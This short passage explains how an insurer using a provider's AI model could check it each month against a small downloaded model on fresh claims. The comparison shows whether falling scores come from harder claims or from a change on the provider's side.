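Even an insurer that stays with a provider's API could run a small downloaded model alongside the assistant on a fresh sample of claims each month. If both scores fall, the claims have probably become harder, perhaps because a storm has brought in thousands of blurred photographs. If only the assistant's score falls, the insurer has a good reason to ask the provider what changed.
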